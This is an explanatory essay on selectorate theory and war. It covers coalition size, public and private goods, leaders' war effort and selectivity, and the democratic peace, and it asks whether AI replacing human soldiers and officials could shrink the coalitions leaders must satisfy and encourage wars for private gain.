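# Selectorate theory and war: does AI shrink the coalitions leaders must satisfy?

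## Leaders, their supporters and the argument about AI and war

Selectorate theory, from political science, assumes that leaders want to stay in office and explains their choices, from public spending to war, by the number of supporters they need to stay there. Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith, developed it in the late 1990s and applied it to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999). The democratic peace, as summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications*, is the observation that democracies almost never fight one another, although they are about as prone to conflict in general as other states. Some scholars attribute this to shared norms, but the 1999 paper attributes it to leaders' desire to stay in office. A democratic leader is more likely than an autocrat to lose office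 after a defeat. Democratic leaders therefore start only wars they expect to win and shift more resources into winning once at war, which makes them poor targets for each other.

The full statement of the theory came four years later in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), a book about why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the 2003 book's statistical method biases its results. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the book's main concepts are in dictatorships without working rules of succession.

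### Who keeps a leader in office

The selectorate (S) is the part of a country's residents (N) that has at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. "Coalition" in this sense means supporters at home, not an alliance of states.

Selectorates vary greatly in size. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose his successor from three candidates. Nobody else had any part in the choice, according to Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence, so the selectorate included nearly the whole electorate. This helped Soviet leaders, who could easily replace a disloyal supporter.

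A challenger is a rival who offers the selectorate a different division of the government's resources. In the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), a challenger who wants to take office must draw away enough of the leader's supporters to leave the leader without a winning coalition, and must also gather a winning coalition of his own. Supporters who think of defecting compare the two offers, but they also have to consider that the challenger, once in power, may leave them out of the coalition. This risk gives them a reason to stay with the leader, known as the loyalty effect, which is strongest when W is small relative to S.

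Leaders can reward supporters with public goods or private goods. Public goods, such as national security, the rule of law and public health, reach everyone in the country. Private goods, such as state monopolies, kickbacks and contracts for friends, go only to chosen supporters. Most policies provide some of both. An army may protect every resident while its procurement budget enriches a crony. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who described African governments that bought crops from all farmers at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then used cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to favour some farmers. Each supporter's share of private goods shrinks as more supporters share them, so in the formal model in the next section, leaders with large coalitions lean towards public goods.

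War can bring both public and private goods. A victory may make the border safer for everyone in the country, or it may deliver land, money and contracts that the leader can hand to a few people. Spoils are gains that a leader can hand out as private goods. A private-benefit war is one that a leader fights mainly for spoils that go to the leader and a few supporters.

### Counting the coalition

In a country with 40 million voters, a directly elected president in a two-candidate race needs half of them, or 20 million, to win. If the country instead elects a parliament from single-member districts and two parties compete, the prime minister's party needs half the voters in half the districts, or 10 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, write these as W = S/2 and W = S/4, where W is the number of supporters a leader needs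 and S is the number of people who can vote. Most people would call both systems democracies, but the president must please twice as many people as the prime minister.

A third serious contender lowers the number of votes a candidate needs to win. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 per cent of the vote, and he might have won with just over George Bush's 38 per cent.

A dictatorship that depends on a small circle can have the same S and a W thousands of times smaller. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the support of the Republican Guard and of his close kin, the Takriti clan, kept Hussein in power. They also cite the Congo of the late nineteenth century, which King Leopold of Belgium ruled with the backing of the Force Publique, the small body of henchmen who ran his extractive regime.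 No formula gives W for regimes like these, so an analyst has to work out whose desertion would bring the ruler down.

Coalition size tracks democracy closely only at the extremes. In many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders have to satisfy a few patrons more than the voters. India accordingly scores lower on the four authors' index of coalition size (0.75) than on their index of democracy (usually between 0.90 and 0.95). This suggests that a coalition can be narrow even where elections are free and competitive, so if AI does shrink coalitions, it could do so without a coup or a change in the constitution.

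### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people, destroys buildings and diverts money to weapons, so the two sides have less to divide after it than before. Powell (2006) points out that some division of the original total would usually have given each side more than it will have after a war. Leaders who can foresee the damage should therefore prefer to settle, even when their interests clash and even when one side is much stronger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. He argues that most standard explanations miss it because they give reasons a leader might want to fight without showing what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal that both would have preferred to war.

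The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon illustrates it with two states that have $100 to divide. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20). Neither should accept less than that, but every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, suppose state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and war costs them c(A) and c(B), as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c(A) and p + c(B), a range that widens as the costs of war rise.

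Rational states can still fail to reach a bargain. Each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and have reason to bluff about them. Or one side may be unable to trust the other to keep the bargain later. Fearon regards these as the two convincing explanations for war between states that act as single, rational units.

States are not single units, though, and the leader who orders a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon considers this "very important empirically" but sets it aside. Selectorate theory is largely an attempt to work out what follows from it. Suppose that, in the example, each leader personally feels only $2 of the $20 that war costs the country. War is now worth $48 to each of them, and the number of whole-dollar splits that both prefer to fighting falls from 39 to three ($49/$51, $50/$50 and $51/$49).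 A deal is still possible, so low personal costs do not by themselves produce a war, but they leave very little room for a bluff or a misjudgement.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about AI begins with the people whose work a government needs, whether or not they have a say in who leads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If machines did that work, the state would lose a reason to keep them content.

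*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. Leaders found it easier to raise mass armies when they extended political rights to the people who served in them, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Factory owners also came to need educated workers. The review finds much weaker support for the idea that rulers gave way mainly because they feared revolt. If elites extended the vote more because they needed people than because they feared them, a technology that removes that need is a more serious threat to voting rights.

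Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the extreme case of this argument. Military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then not need human supporters to stage a coup.

The link between selectorate theory and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, is at least ten years old. Roff (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, urged people who debate these weapons to think about their use at home as much as between states. A reader commented that even modest versions could reduce the loyal forces a regime needs to survive, and called those forces the "selectorate". "Winning coalition" is a closer term, but soldiers belong to the coalition only if the leader's hold on office depends on their support. Leaders need soldiers' labour, and whether that amounts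 to needing their support is one of the harder questions in the argument.

These writers focus mainly on repression, coups and the decline of democracy. Selectorate theory connects these concerns to war, and the resulting argument has five premises.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Small-coalition leaders choose, fight and settle wars differently from large-coalition leaders, and private gain weighs more with them. | "How coalition size decides what leaders give their supporters"; "How hard leaders fight and which wars they choose"; "What leaders fight for and the terms they settle on"; "How well the evidence supports the theory" |
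| 2. Coalitions are broad partly because leaders need many people's work. | "Supporters leaders must please and people whose work they need" |
| 3. AI can do that work. | "Replacing soldiers"; "Replacing workers and officials" |
| 4. Leaders can turn this lower need into a smaller coalition without coming to depend on new people. | "Whether AI suppliers and existing institutions keep coalitions wide" |
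| 5. Private-benefit wars then become more common. | "Whether smaller coalitions would mean more wars for private gain" |

The first premise is intuitive, since a province's revenues are worth more to each of fifty generals than to each of twenty million voters. But Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) models democracies whose citizens would share the gains of conquest, and there each citizen stands to gain less from a victory than an autocrat would and also to lose less from a defeat, because higher taxes are a smaller blow than losing office. Which effect dominates in the model depends on how costly war is and how much people dislike risk. A leader with a small coalition may therefore care more about spoils without being more willing to fight for them.

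The argument depends a good deal on how much the word "partly" in premise 2 covers. Oil offers a rough comparison. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders with revenue from oil or foreign aid, which requires little work from citizens, can restrict a free press and freedom of assembly without losing much income. Leaders who live off taxes on a productive population would lose much more. On their account, this mechanism is strongest where the coalition is already small, so it is uncertain how far a broad coalition would shrink if leaders needed less labour.

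Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because both are about doing without people. Premise 3 concerns what machines can do. An army of drones could satisfy it completely and still leave a ruler dependent on the engineers who maintain the software, or on a foreign company that can switch it off. If the ruler could not survive without their support, they would now belong to the coalition, and W might be no smaller than before. Law and habit could also keep W large. A president who no longer needs anyone's labour still needs half the votes for as long as elections decide who governs.

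The comparison in premise 5 is with a world in which leaders still need the people AI would replace. The premise holds only if leaders with smaller coalitions want spoils more and bargaining fails more often when they do. A ruler who wants a neighbour's oilfield may get part of it by threatening war, because a weaker neighbour may prefer giving up a share to losing a war. The ruler would then gain privately without fighting a private-benefit war.

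## How coalition size decides what leaders give their supporters

Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend on keeping her supporters loyal. She can buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country, or she can divide the money equally among her coalition. With ten supporters, each share is $100, and all ten would rather have the money. With 50, a share is worth the same as the public good. With 100, each share is only $10, and they prefer the public good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this example to introduce the formal model in their 2002 article. A leader with ten supporters would hand out the cash even in a country of 1,000 residents, where the public good would be worth $20,000 in total, because people outside the coalition have no influence on her choice.

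The example assumes that the leader spends the whole $1,000. She would rather keep some of it, and how much she can keep depends on what a rival could offer her supporters.

### The leader's offer and the challenger's

The model is a game that repeats indefinitely. At the start of each round, the leader names her coalition and announces how many public goods she will provide and how much each supporter will get in private goods. She keeps whatever revenue is left. A challenger sees this, names his own coalition and makes a rival offer. The members of the selectorate then choose simultaneously between the two. The winner carries out his or her offer, and the next round begins with a new challenger.

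The leader has to pay every supporter, so she takes on only the W she needs, and the challenger can break her coalition by winning over one member. He also needs W supporters, and he fills the other places with people outside her coalition, who are easy to attract because they get no private goods from her. His best offer is to spend all the revenue on these W people in the first round and keep nothing for himself.

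If only the current round mattered, the leader would have to match this and keep nothing either, but the later rounds give her an advantage. In the model, each member of the selectorate has some personal attachment to any given leader, called affinity, which might come from friendship or a shared ideology. Everyone knows who is attached to the present leader, but nobody learns who is attached to the challenger until he takes office. He will then want a coalition of the people most attached to him, because they are the hardest for the next challenger to lure away. The person whose defection put him in power may not be among them. He can promise beforehand to keep that person on, but nothing will hold him to it.

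The defector's chance of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition is W/S. In a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1 per cent if the coalition has ten members and 40 per cent if it has 400. The loyalty effect also depends on how much an excluded supporter loses, which is only the private goods. In a small coalition, these make up most of what a supporter receives, and a defector is unlikely to get them back.

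### How much loyalty costs

The leader spends just enough to make the supporter whom the challenger is courting indifferent between staying and leaving. Let R be the government's revenue and m the amount the leader spends. Let v(m) be the value to a supporter of the best mix of goods that m can buy, and u(m) the value of the public goods in that mix, which is all an outsider gets. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a benefit in the next round counts compared with the same benefit now. If affinities are small enough to ignore, m has to satisfy

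v(m) = (1 − δ) · v(R) + δ · [(W/S) · v(m) + (1 − W/S) · u(m)]

The left side is what the supporter gets in each round by staying. The right side is a weighted average of what the supporter would get by defecting, first in the round when the challenger spends all of R and then in the rounds that follow. In those later rounds the new leader spends m, as the old one did, and the defector receives the full package with probability W/S and otherwise only the public goods.

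The leader also divides m between public and private goods. An extra unit of public goods costs a fixed price, p, however many people enjoy it. Giving every supporter an extra unit of private goods costs W. She divides the money so that the last dollar spent on either kind adds equally to a supporter's welfare. As W grows, private goods become more expensive relative to public goods, so she shifts towards public goods.

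### An illustration with three coalitions

A hypothetical example illustrates how the two conditions work together. Suppose a supporter's welfare is √x + √g, where x is the quantity of public goods and g is the quantity of private goods each supporter receives. Let the price of public goods be 100, the selectorate 1,000 people and the discount factor 0.5.

With these numbers, the leader divides her money best when √g = (100/W) · √x. She then spends 100/W times as much on private goods, W · g in total, as on public goods. With ten supporters she spends ten times as much on private goods as on public goods, with 100 she spends the same on each, and with 400 she spends a quarter as much on private goods. Public goods therefore take W/(W + 100) of her spending, which is 9, 50 and 80 per cent in these three cases.

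With square roots, the value of the best mix rises with the square root of spending, so v(m)/v(R) = √(m/R). Public goods also supply a share W/(W + 100) of a supporter's welfare. Putting both into the spending condition gives

√(m/R) = (1 − δ) / [1 − δ · W/S − δ · (1 − W/S) · W/(W + 100)]

For ten supporters, the right side is 0.5/(1 − 0.005 − 0.045) = 0.526. Its square is 0.277, so the leader spends about 28 per cent of revenue. For 100 supporters, the right side is 0.5/(1 − 0.05 − 0.225) = 0.690 and its square is 0.476, so the leader spends about 48 per cent. For 400, the right side is 0.5/(1 − 0.2 − 0.24) = 0.893 and its square is 0.797, so the leader spends about 80 per cent.

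| Coalition size (W) | Defector's chance of a later place | Public goods as share of spending | Share of revenue spent | Share of revenue the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| 400 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A leader with a larger coalition spends more and puts a larger share of that spending into public goods. The leader spends about 2.5 per cent of revenue on public goods when the coalition has ten members and about 64 per cent when it has 400.

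The amounts depend heavily on the discount factor. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the leader with ten supporters spends about 1 per cent of revenue and the leader with 400 spends about 23 per cent. Patient supporters care more about later rounds, where the leader has the advantage over the challenger, so she can pay them less now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that patience works against the citizens here, although political scientists often see it as helping cooperation. The leader with the larger coalition spends more at either discount factor, but the percentages are not forecasts for real governments.

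### Who gains from a small coalition

Leaders keep what they do not spend, so they prefer a small winning coalition and a large selectorate. In the illustration, a leader with ten supporters spends 28 per cent of revenue if the selectorate has 1,000 members. With a selectorate of 20, the leader would have to spend 47 per cent, because half of those eligible would be in any coalition and a defector would have an even chance of a place in the next one. The best arrangement for a leader is therefore universal suffrage with rigged elections, which makes the selectorate very large and keeps the winning coalition very small.

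The authors suggest that a leader can also use the unspent money to buy back supporters in a crisis, which would help explain why autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democrats on average. This is a conjecture, because no leader loses office in the model's equilibrium. The same money could pay for a war effort, meaning the extra resources a leader moves into winning a war, but the 2002 model doesn't include wars.

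People outside the coalition always do better when W is larger, because they receive only public goods. Supporters may gain or lose, depending on the coalition's initial size. New members dilute each supporter's private goods, but they also weaken the loyalty effect and force the leader to spend more. In the illustration, a supporter's welfare falls until the coalition has about 150 members and then slowly rises. If a coalition of 400 shrank to 100, even the 100 who kept their places would be slightly worse off than before. If it shrank to ten, the ten would be much better off. If a leader wanted to use AI to do without most supporters, they might therefore resist a moderate cut more firmly than their own risk of dismissal would suggest, while a very small inner circle could have good reason to help.

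These results assume that a leader needs the support of no more than about half of the selectorate. Above half, they reverse. If a challenger needs 700 supporters out of 1,000, the leader can block him by keeping the support of 301 people. If he needs 900, she has to keep only 101. A rule that makes a leader very hard to remove can therefore leave her with fewer people to please, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect this is why such systems are rare.

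Revenue is also fixed in the model. The authors outline an extension in which leaders set the tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. A leader with a small coalition taxes heavily, since she can compensate her few supporters or exempt them. The authors call such leaders "reverse Robin Hoods". When the coalition includes most of the country, her supporters pay most of the taxes, so the leader keeps rates lower and gives up some revenue.

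### When supporters also doubt the leader

The loyalty effect, as described in the 2002 article, depends on the strong assumption that a leader's current supporters are certain to keep their places for as long as she rules. Many dictators' supporters have had no such certainty. Stalin and Mao purged their parties on a huge scale, and Saddam Hussein destroyed nearly all of his closest associates.

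Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, compares the original assumption with the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their places under the present leader as under the challenger. The leader then has no advantage in later rounds, so she must match the challenger's best offer in full and keeps nothing for herself. Zeilberger works through an example with 300 essential supporters in a selectorate of 10,000, in which public goods make the economy more productive and so raise revenue. The leader keeps about a fifth of revenue when supporters are sure of their places. If they are unsure, public goods are about 70 per cent higher and each supporter's private goods about 20 per cent higher. The difference fades as the coalition grows, because supporters in a large coalition have less to lose from exclusion.

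This gives supporters an odd interest in purges, because those who survive one now know that loyalty does not protect them and can therefore demand more from the leader. Zeilberger admits that the predicted rise in public goods is hard to find under Stalin or Idi Amin, and suggests that these rulers may have weakened their potential challengers so badly that supporters had no one else to back. I would therefore be cautious about applying the result to them.

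 A purge that also removes every plausible rival frightens supporters without raising their price.

A leader openly replacing officials with AI systems could face the same difficulty. The remaining officials would expect to lose their places under her as well as under a rival, so they would have less reason to stay loyal. She might have to pay them more until she no longer needed them.

Most leaders fall between Zeilberger's two extremes, and their position changes over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) assume that a leader learns only gradually which supporters she likes and trusts, partly because all of them try to look trustworthy. She replaces the others as she identifies them. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original cabinet ministers had gone by the end of 1959, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. Supporters who survive these early years are more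 secure. Suppose, for illustration, that a new leader trusts half of her coalition and identifies one in five of the rest each round. A supporter's risk of dismissal is then 10 per cent in the first round and, for those who survive, about 2 per cent ten rounds later. New leaders therefore have to reward their supporters well, while established ones can give less and shift towards private goods.

In a 2023 draft of the paper, Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, using an index of coalition size that runs from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 was associated with an increase in total rewards of about one standard deviation, a measure of how much values typically vary across countries and years. Time in office mattered far less, with total rewards falling by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation between a leader's first year and tenth. However, about four-fifths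 of the estimated effect of coalition size comes from freedom of assembly, which is counted in total rewards but is hard to separate from the open competition that usually comes with a large coalition. For public goods alone, the same rise in coalition size was associated with an increase of about two-fifths of a standard deviation.

### Whether public goods can buy support

In the model, a supporter who defects brings down the leader, so each supporter's choice determines which public goods the country gets. A voter in a large democracy doesn't have that power. If one voter out of 20 million abandons the president, the president stays in office and the voter still gets clean air and secure borders.

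With 100 supporters in the $1,000 example, the public good is worth $20 to each of them and a private payment only $10. But if no single supporter can affect the outcome, each gets the $20 whether or not they support the leader, while the leader can withhold the $10 from anyone who deserts. The private payment therefore gives each supporter a stronger reason to stay, even though it is smaller.

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the prediction about public goods depends on peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. In their simpler models, leaders with large coalitions do not necessarily rely on public goods. They may be more likely to provide club goods, which everyone in a group shares but outsiders cannot use, such as a clinic open only to the residents of one district. Arena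 and Nicoletti still think coalition size matters and want to revise the theory.

The 2002 article gives some reason to take the objection seriously. It predicts that if a challenger did not have to assemble W supporters of his own, the leader would recruit more supporters than she needed. She could then lose any one of them and stay in power.

Two of the theory's founders, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, had already looked for a reason why one vote might matter to the person who casts it. Their *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) shows that a party can win wide support by making a group's rewards depend on how strongly the group votes for it. For instance, a party might promise a clinic to whichever of ten wards gives it the most votes. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but it has a better chance of deciding which ward comes first. *Group Incentives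 and Rational Voting* (2011) extends the argument to elections whose winner is obvious in advance. People may still vote in these elections to win the prize for their group, or to keep their group from being punished as the least supportive.

This answer restores the individual voter's incentive, but the clinic is a club good, so anyone who gives the answer comes close to conceding Arena and Nicoletti's point. Leaders with large coalitions still have to spread benefits more widely than leaders with small ones, since a clinic serves a whole ward and a bribe serves one person, but the benefits need not reach everyone. A leader who depends on millions of voters could gain from a war that brought contracts to a few large regions while the rest of the country helped pay for it.

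## How hard leaders fight and which wars they choose

A leader at war has to divide her money between trying to win and rewarding her supporters. The choice resembles the $1,000 example, with victory in place of the public good. In 2004 the four founders of selectorate theory gave a rule for when a leader will make a war effort.

### The effort rule

Let R be the money the leader could add to the war, W the number of supporters she needs and v the value of victory to each of them. Assume that she wins if she adds the money and loses if she doesn't. The war also does some harm, k, to each supporter either way, through higher prices or deaths in the family. If she adds the money, each supporter ends up with v − k. If she hands it out instead, each ends up with R/W − k. The harm cancels, so supporters prefer the effort when

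v > R/W

If a leader has $1,000 to spend and victory is worth $20 to each supporter, the threshold is again 50 supporters. Members of a smaller coalition would rather take the cash and lose the war.

The harm may be greater in one case than in the other, but this changes the threshold more than the logic. Suppose the harm, k, is worth $5 and the enemy stops shooting once it meets no serious resistance, so only a country that fights on suffers. The rule becomes v > R/W + k, and the leader needs about 67 supporters before the effort is worthwhile. If weak resistance causes the extra suffering instead, the rule is v > R/W − k and the threshold falls to 40.

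Extra money also rarely turns certain defeat into certain victory. If it raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, it is worth only $5 to each supporter, and the leader needs more than 200 supporters to justify spending it on the war. The rule therefore matters most in wars that could go either way, since no leader has much reason to spend more on a war she is already winning.

The most important assumption is that victory is a public good, worth $20 to each supporter however many there are. If victory instead brought $2,000 in plunder for the coalition to share, each supporter would compare 2,000/W with 1,000/W. W would cancel, and a leader with ten supporters would fight as hard as one with 400. The rule therefore fits wars over security or another government's policies much better than wars for spoils.

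It also assumes that a defeated leader still has the money to hand out. An enemy that intends to annex the country or install a new ruler threatens the leader's office directly, which gives even a small-coalition leader strong reason to spend on the war. The theory's founders allow a related exception for an autocrat who discovers during the war that her hold on office is weaker than it first looked. They expect this to be fairly rare, because in their evidence defeated autocrats lose office less often than defeated democrats.

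The founders used the theory to reconcile two famous pieces of military advice, arguing that each was good advice for the kind of leader its author served. Sun Tzu, writing for a monarch some 2,500 years ago, recommended short campaigns and warned against calling up troops a second time. Caspar Weinberger, the American secretary of defense, said in 1984 that the United States should commit troops to combat only wholeheartedly and with a clear intention of winning.

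### Why some leaders want better odds

A leader who loses a war can still reward her supporters with the money she did not spend on it. If she has $1,000 left and ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and few would risk that for an uncertain place in a rival's coalition. With 400 supporters, she can give each only $2.50. They would receive much the same under anyone else, so she has little to offer them except success. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore think that defeat is more dangerous for leaders with large coalitions, and that this danger makes them choosier about wars.

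A simple calculation shows how the fear of removal raises the odds a leader requires. Let p be her chance of winning, b her personal gain from victory, L the cost to her of losing office and d the probability that a defeat removes her. If she is safe in office after a victory or without a war, fighting pays when p · b is greater than (1 − p) · d · L, which means

p > dL / (b + dL)

Suppose a leader values victory at 20 and losing office at −100. If she has an 80 per cent chance of losing office after a defeat, she needs an 80 per cent chance of winning before she will fight. If she has a 20 per cent chance of losing office after a defeat, she needs only a 50 per cent chance of winning.

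But leaders also differ in how much they lose when they fall from office. A defeated prime minister may retire, while a fallen dictator may go to prison or die. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that this undermines the whole account of selectivity. In the example, if the autocrat loses 400 instead of 100 when she is removed, she needs an 80 per cent chance of winning, just as the democrat does, although defeat removes her only a quarter as often. They also cite evidence that defeat shortens the tenure of autocrats and not of democrats. The prediction that democrats are choosier therefore also requires that the difference in how often defeat removes leaders outweigh the difference in what happens to them afterwards.

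A leader who expects to lose office anyway is also less careful about which wars she fights, because she has little more to lose from defeat. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and it applies to democratic leaders as much as to any others.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, add time in office to the calculation. As in the life-cycle model of Melnick and colleagues, supporters grow more secure the longer a leader rules, which gives them more to lose if she falls. An established autocrat can therefore survive a failure that would remove a new one. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the Suez Crisis of 1956, which came about 18 months into his term. Saddam Hussein had been in power for about ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A US-led military coalition drove his army out, but his core supporters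 stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

Their model also yields a more gradual version of the effort rule. A supporter's welfare is √g + ρ√z + √m, where g is public goods, z is each supporter's private goods, m is effort in the dispute and ρ is the probability that the supporter stays in the coalition long enough to collect the private goods. If public goods cost one unit each and W is a share of the selectorate, a leader with revenue R pleases her supporters most by setting

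m = R / (2 + ρ²/W)

A leader's effort in a dispute rises with the size of her coalition and falls as her supporters become more secure. Suppose a leader needs the support of 5 per cent of the selectorate, would like only 5 per cent of people if she knew them, and discovers half of the supporters she dislikes in each period. She spends about 13 per cent of revenue on a dispute in her first period and about 4.5 per cent once only trusted supporters remain. If both percentages are 50 instead of 5, the figures are 32 and 25 per cent. The small-coalition leader therefore cuts her effort by about two-thirds, while the large-coalition leader cuts hers by less than a quarter.

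Valenzuela Correa and Smith compared these predictions about starting disputes with data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New leaders were similarly unlikely to enter an armed dispute whether their coalitions were large or small. The probability then fell slightly over a large-coalition leader's tenure and rose over a small-coalition leader's, most clearly for disputes that the leader started. A small coalition seems to make leaders bolder only after they have worked out whom they trust. If AI let an established leader dismiss most of her coalition, she could keep the people she already trusted, so she might skip the cautious early years.

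### How the 1999 model produces peace between democracies

The 1999 article combines effort with selectivity. To see how they interact, suppose that a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total military strength, and that large-coalition leaders raise their strength by half once a war begins. Suppose also, as in the first example above, that large-coalition leaders attack only if they have at least an 80 per cent chance of winning, while small-coalition leaders need only 50 per cent. The table shows how strong the attacker must be relative to its target before the war.

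| Attacker | Target | Strength the attacker needs, as a multiple of the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Large coalition | Large coalition | 4.0 |
| Large coalition | Small coalition | 2.7 |
| Small coalition | Large coalition | 1.5 |
| Small coalition | Small coalition | 1.0 |

Each kind of attacker needs 50 per cent more strength against a large-coalition target than against a small-coalition one, because the large-coalition target will try harder. Two large-coalition states are the least likely to meet this strength requirement, since one has to be four times as strong as the other.

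Even then, a war needs two willing sides. A large-coalition leader who has at most a 20 per cent chance of winning expects to lose office if she is defeated, so she would rather make concessions than fight. A small-coalition leader facing the same odds may fight anyway, since she has a good chance of surviving a defeat. The model thus allows for wars between democracies and autocracies, which have been fairly common, but implies that wars between democracies are rare. A strong democracy can still threaten a weak one, and the theory predicts that the weak one will back down.

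Fearon's model in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* can produce peace between democracies even if they fight no harder than autocracies. In one version, citizens of a democracy would not exploit the people of a territory they took over, so they have no reason to invade out of greed. A dictator does, so a democratic neighbour must pay for an army to deter him. This cost makes war more tempting, because a state that defeats its rival can stop arming against it, or at least arm less. Peace in this version depends on what citizens would do with a conquest, whereas in the 1999 model it depends on the risk that leaders run if the conquest fails.

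Some theorists have simulated the ideas about effort and selectivity with invented democracies and autocracies. According to Peace Science Digest, the democratic leaders avoided difficult wars but outspent autocrats once at war, and so won more often. Adding democracies did not reduce the total number of wars until more than half of the states were democratic. The simulated leaders weighed their chances of re-election after a defeat, so their caution comes partly from the design. The threshold is more interesting because it suggests that a few democracies among many autocracies would do little to reduce war.

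### The tests of 2004

The theory's founders built it with known patterns in mind, such as the tendency of democracies to win their wars. Explaining those patterns again would have been weak evidence, so in 2004 they tested five new predictions on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They compared leaders by an index of coalition size and separated wars from disputes short of war using a five-level hostility scale with war at the top.

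Large-coalition leaders were more selective than small-coalition leaders about going to war when their odds of victory were not overwhelming. They were also more selective about lesser disputes, but less so than about war. This fits the calculation above, because a failed dispute is less likely than a lost war to remove a leader, so d is smaller and she requires lower odds of success.

Small-coalition leaders' willingness to enter disputes or wars, by contrast, did not depend on their chances of winning. This finding is stronger than the theory needs, since even a secure autocrat should prefer winning to losing. It makes sense if defeat does such leaders almost no harm, but Kedziora and Stone dispute that premise.

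The predictions about effort concern long wars and their aftermath. Leaders who pick easy wars may win before they need to spend much, so a difference in effort should appear mainly when the first attempt fails. The theory's founders found that democracies did try harder than autocracies in wars that did not end quickly, and demobilised much more slowly afterwards. The political scientist Bruce Russett had already noticed something similar in American experience in 1969. Leaders may demobilise slowly because they still have to protect a public good, such as a new border or a promise from the defeated government, but a country might also keep its army because another enemy has appeared.

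The results on selectivity held whether the founders treated the odds of victory as a continuous scale or divided them at a threshold. Replacing their measure of economic development with energy use or with iron and steel production made no important difference. Comparing each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as geography, also made no important difference. These checks make it less likely that wealth or location explains the pattern. They do less to show that coalition size is responsible rather than something that changes with it, such as a free press.

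### Other reasons democracies might win

According to *Democracy and Victory*, Alexis de Tocqueville, George Kennan and Walter Lippmann considered democracy a liability in war, and this pessimism prevailed during the Cold War. Later research found that democracy was an advantage, and scholars turned to explaining why. If the advantage comes from something other than leaders' effort and careful choice of wars, democratic victories are of little use for testing selectorate theory.

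Allies may explain some democratic victories. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, in *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*, relate victory to the number of states that fight on the same side, which is what "coalition" means in their title. Their examples include the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991. A democracy that wins because many partners join it may not have tried especially hard.

The older evidence for this explanation was thin. The political scientist David Lake had used data on 30 wars involving democracies to argue that democracies form overwhelming alliances. Kedziora and Stone reexamined the data and found that several democracies fought on the same side in only six of these wars, and won four of those. In the Boxer Rebellion and both world wars, autocracies fought alongside them.

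Kedziora and Stone also doubt the effort explanation. Democracies are richer on average, but research has not found that they consistently extract more resources from their economies, and they still win more often when researchers account for military capabilities. This is a serious objection to the idea that democracies win wars because they spend more. It may not settle the matter, because a country's capabilities before a war do not show how much it will add if the war drags on, which is when the 2004 tests found the difference.

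Their own explanation is that autocrats cannot make their generals feel safe. A general knows things about the battlefield that the ruler does not, so the ruler has to let the general decide when to attack and then judge the general's ability by the results. A democratic leader can dismiss an unsuccessful general, who then retires. An autocrat may have reason to execute the general, for instance because she fears a coup, and since no institution stops her, the general has little reason to trust a promise that she won't.

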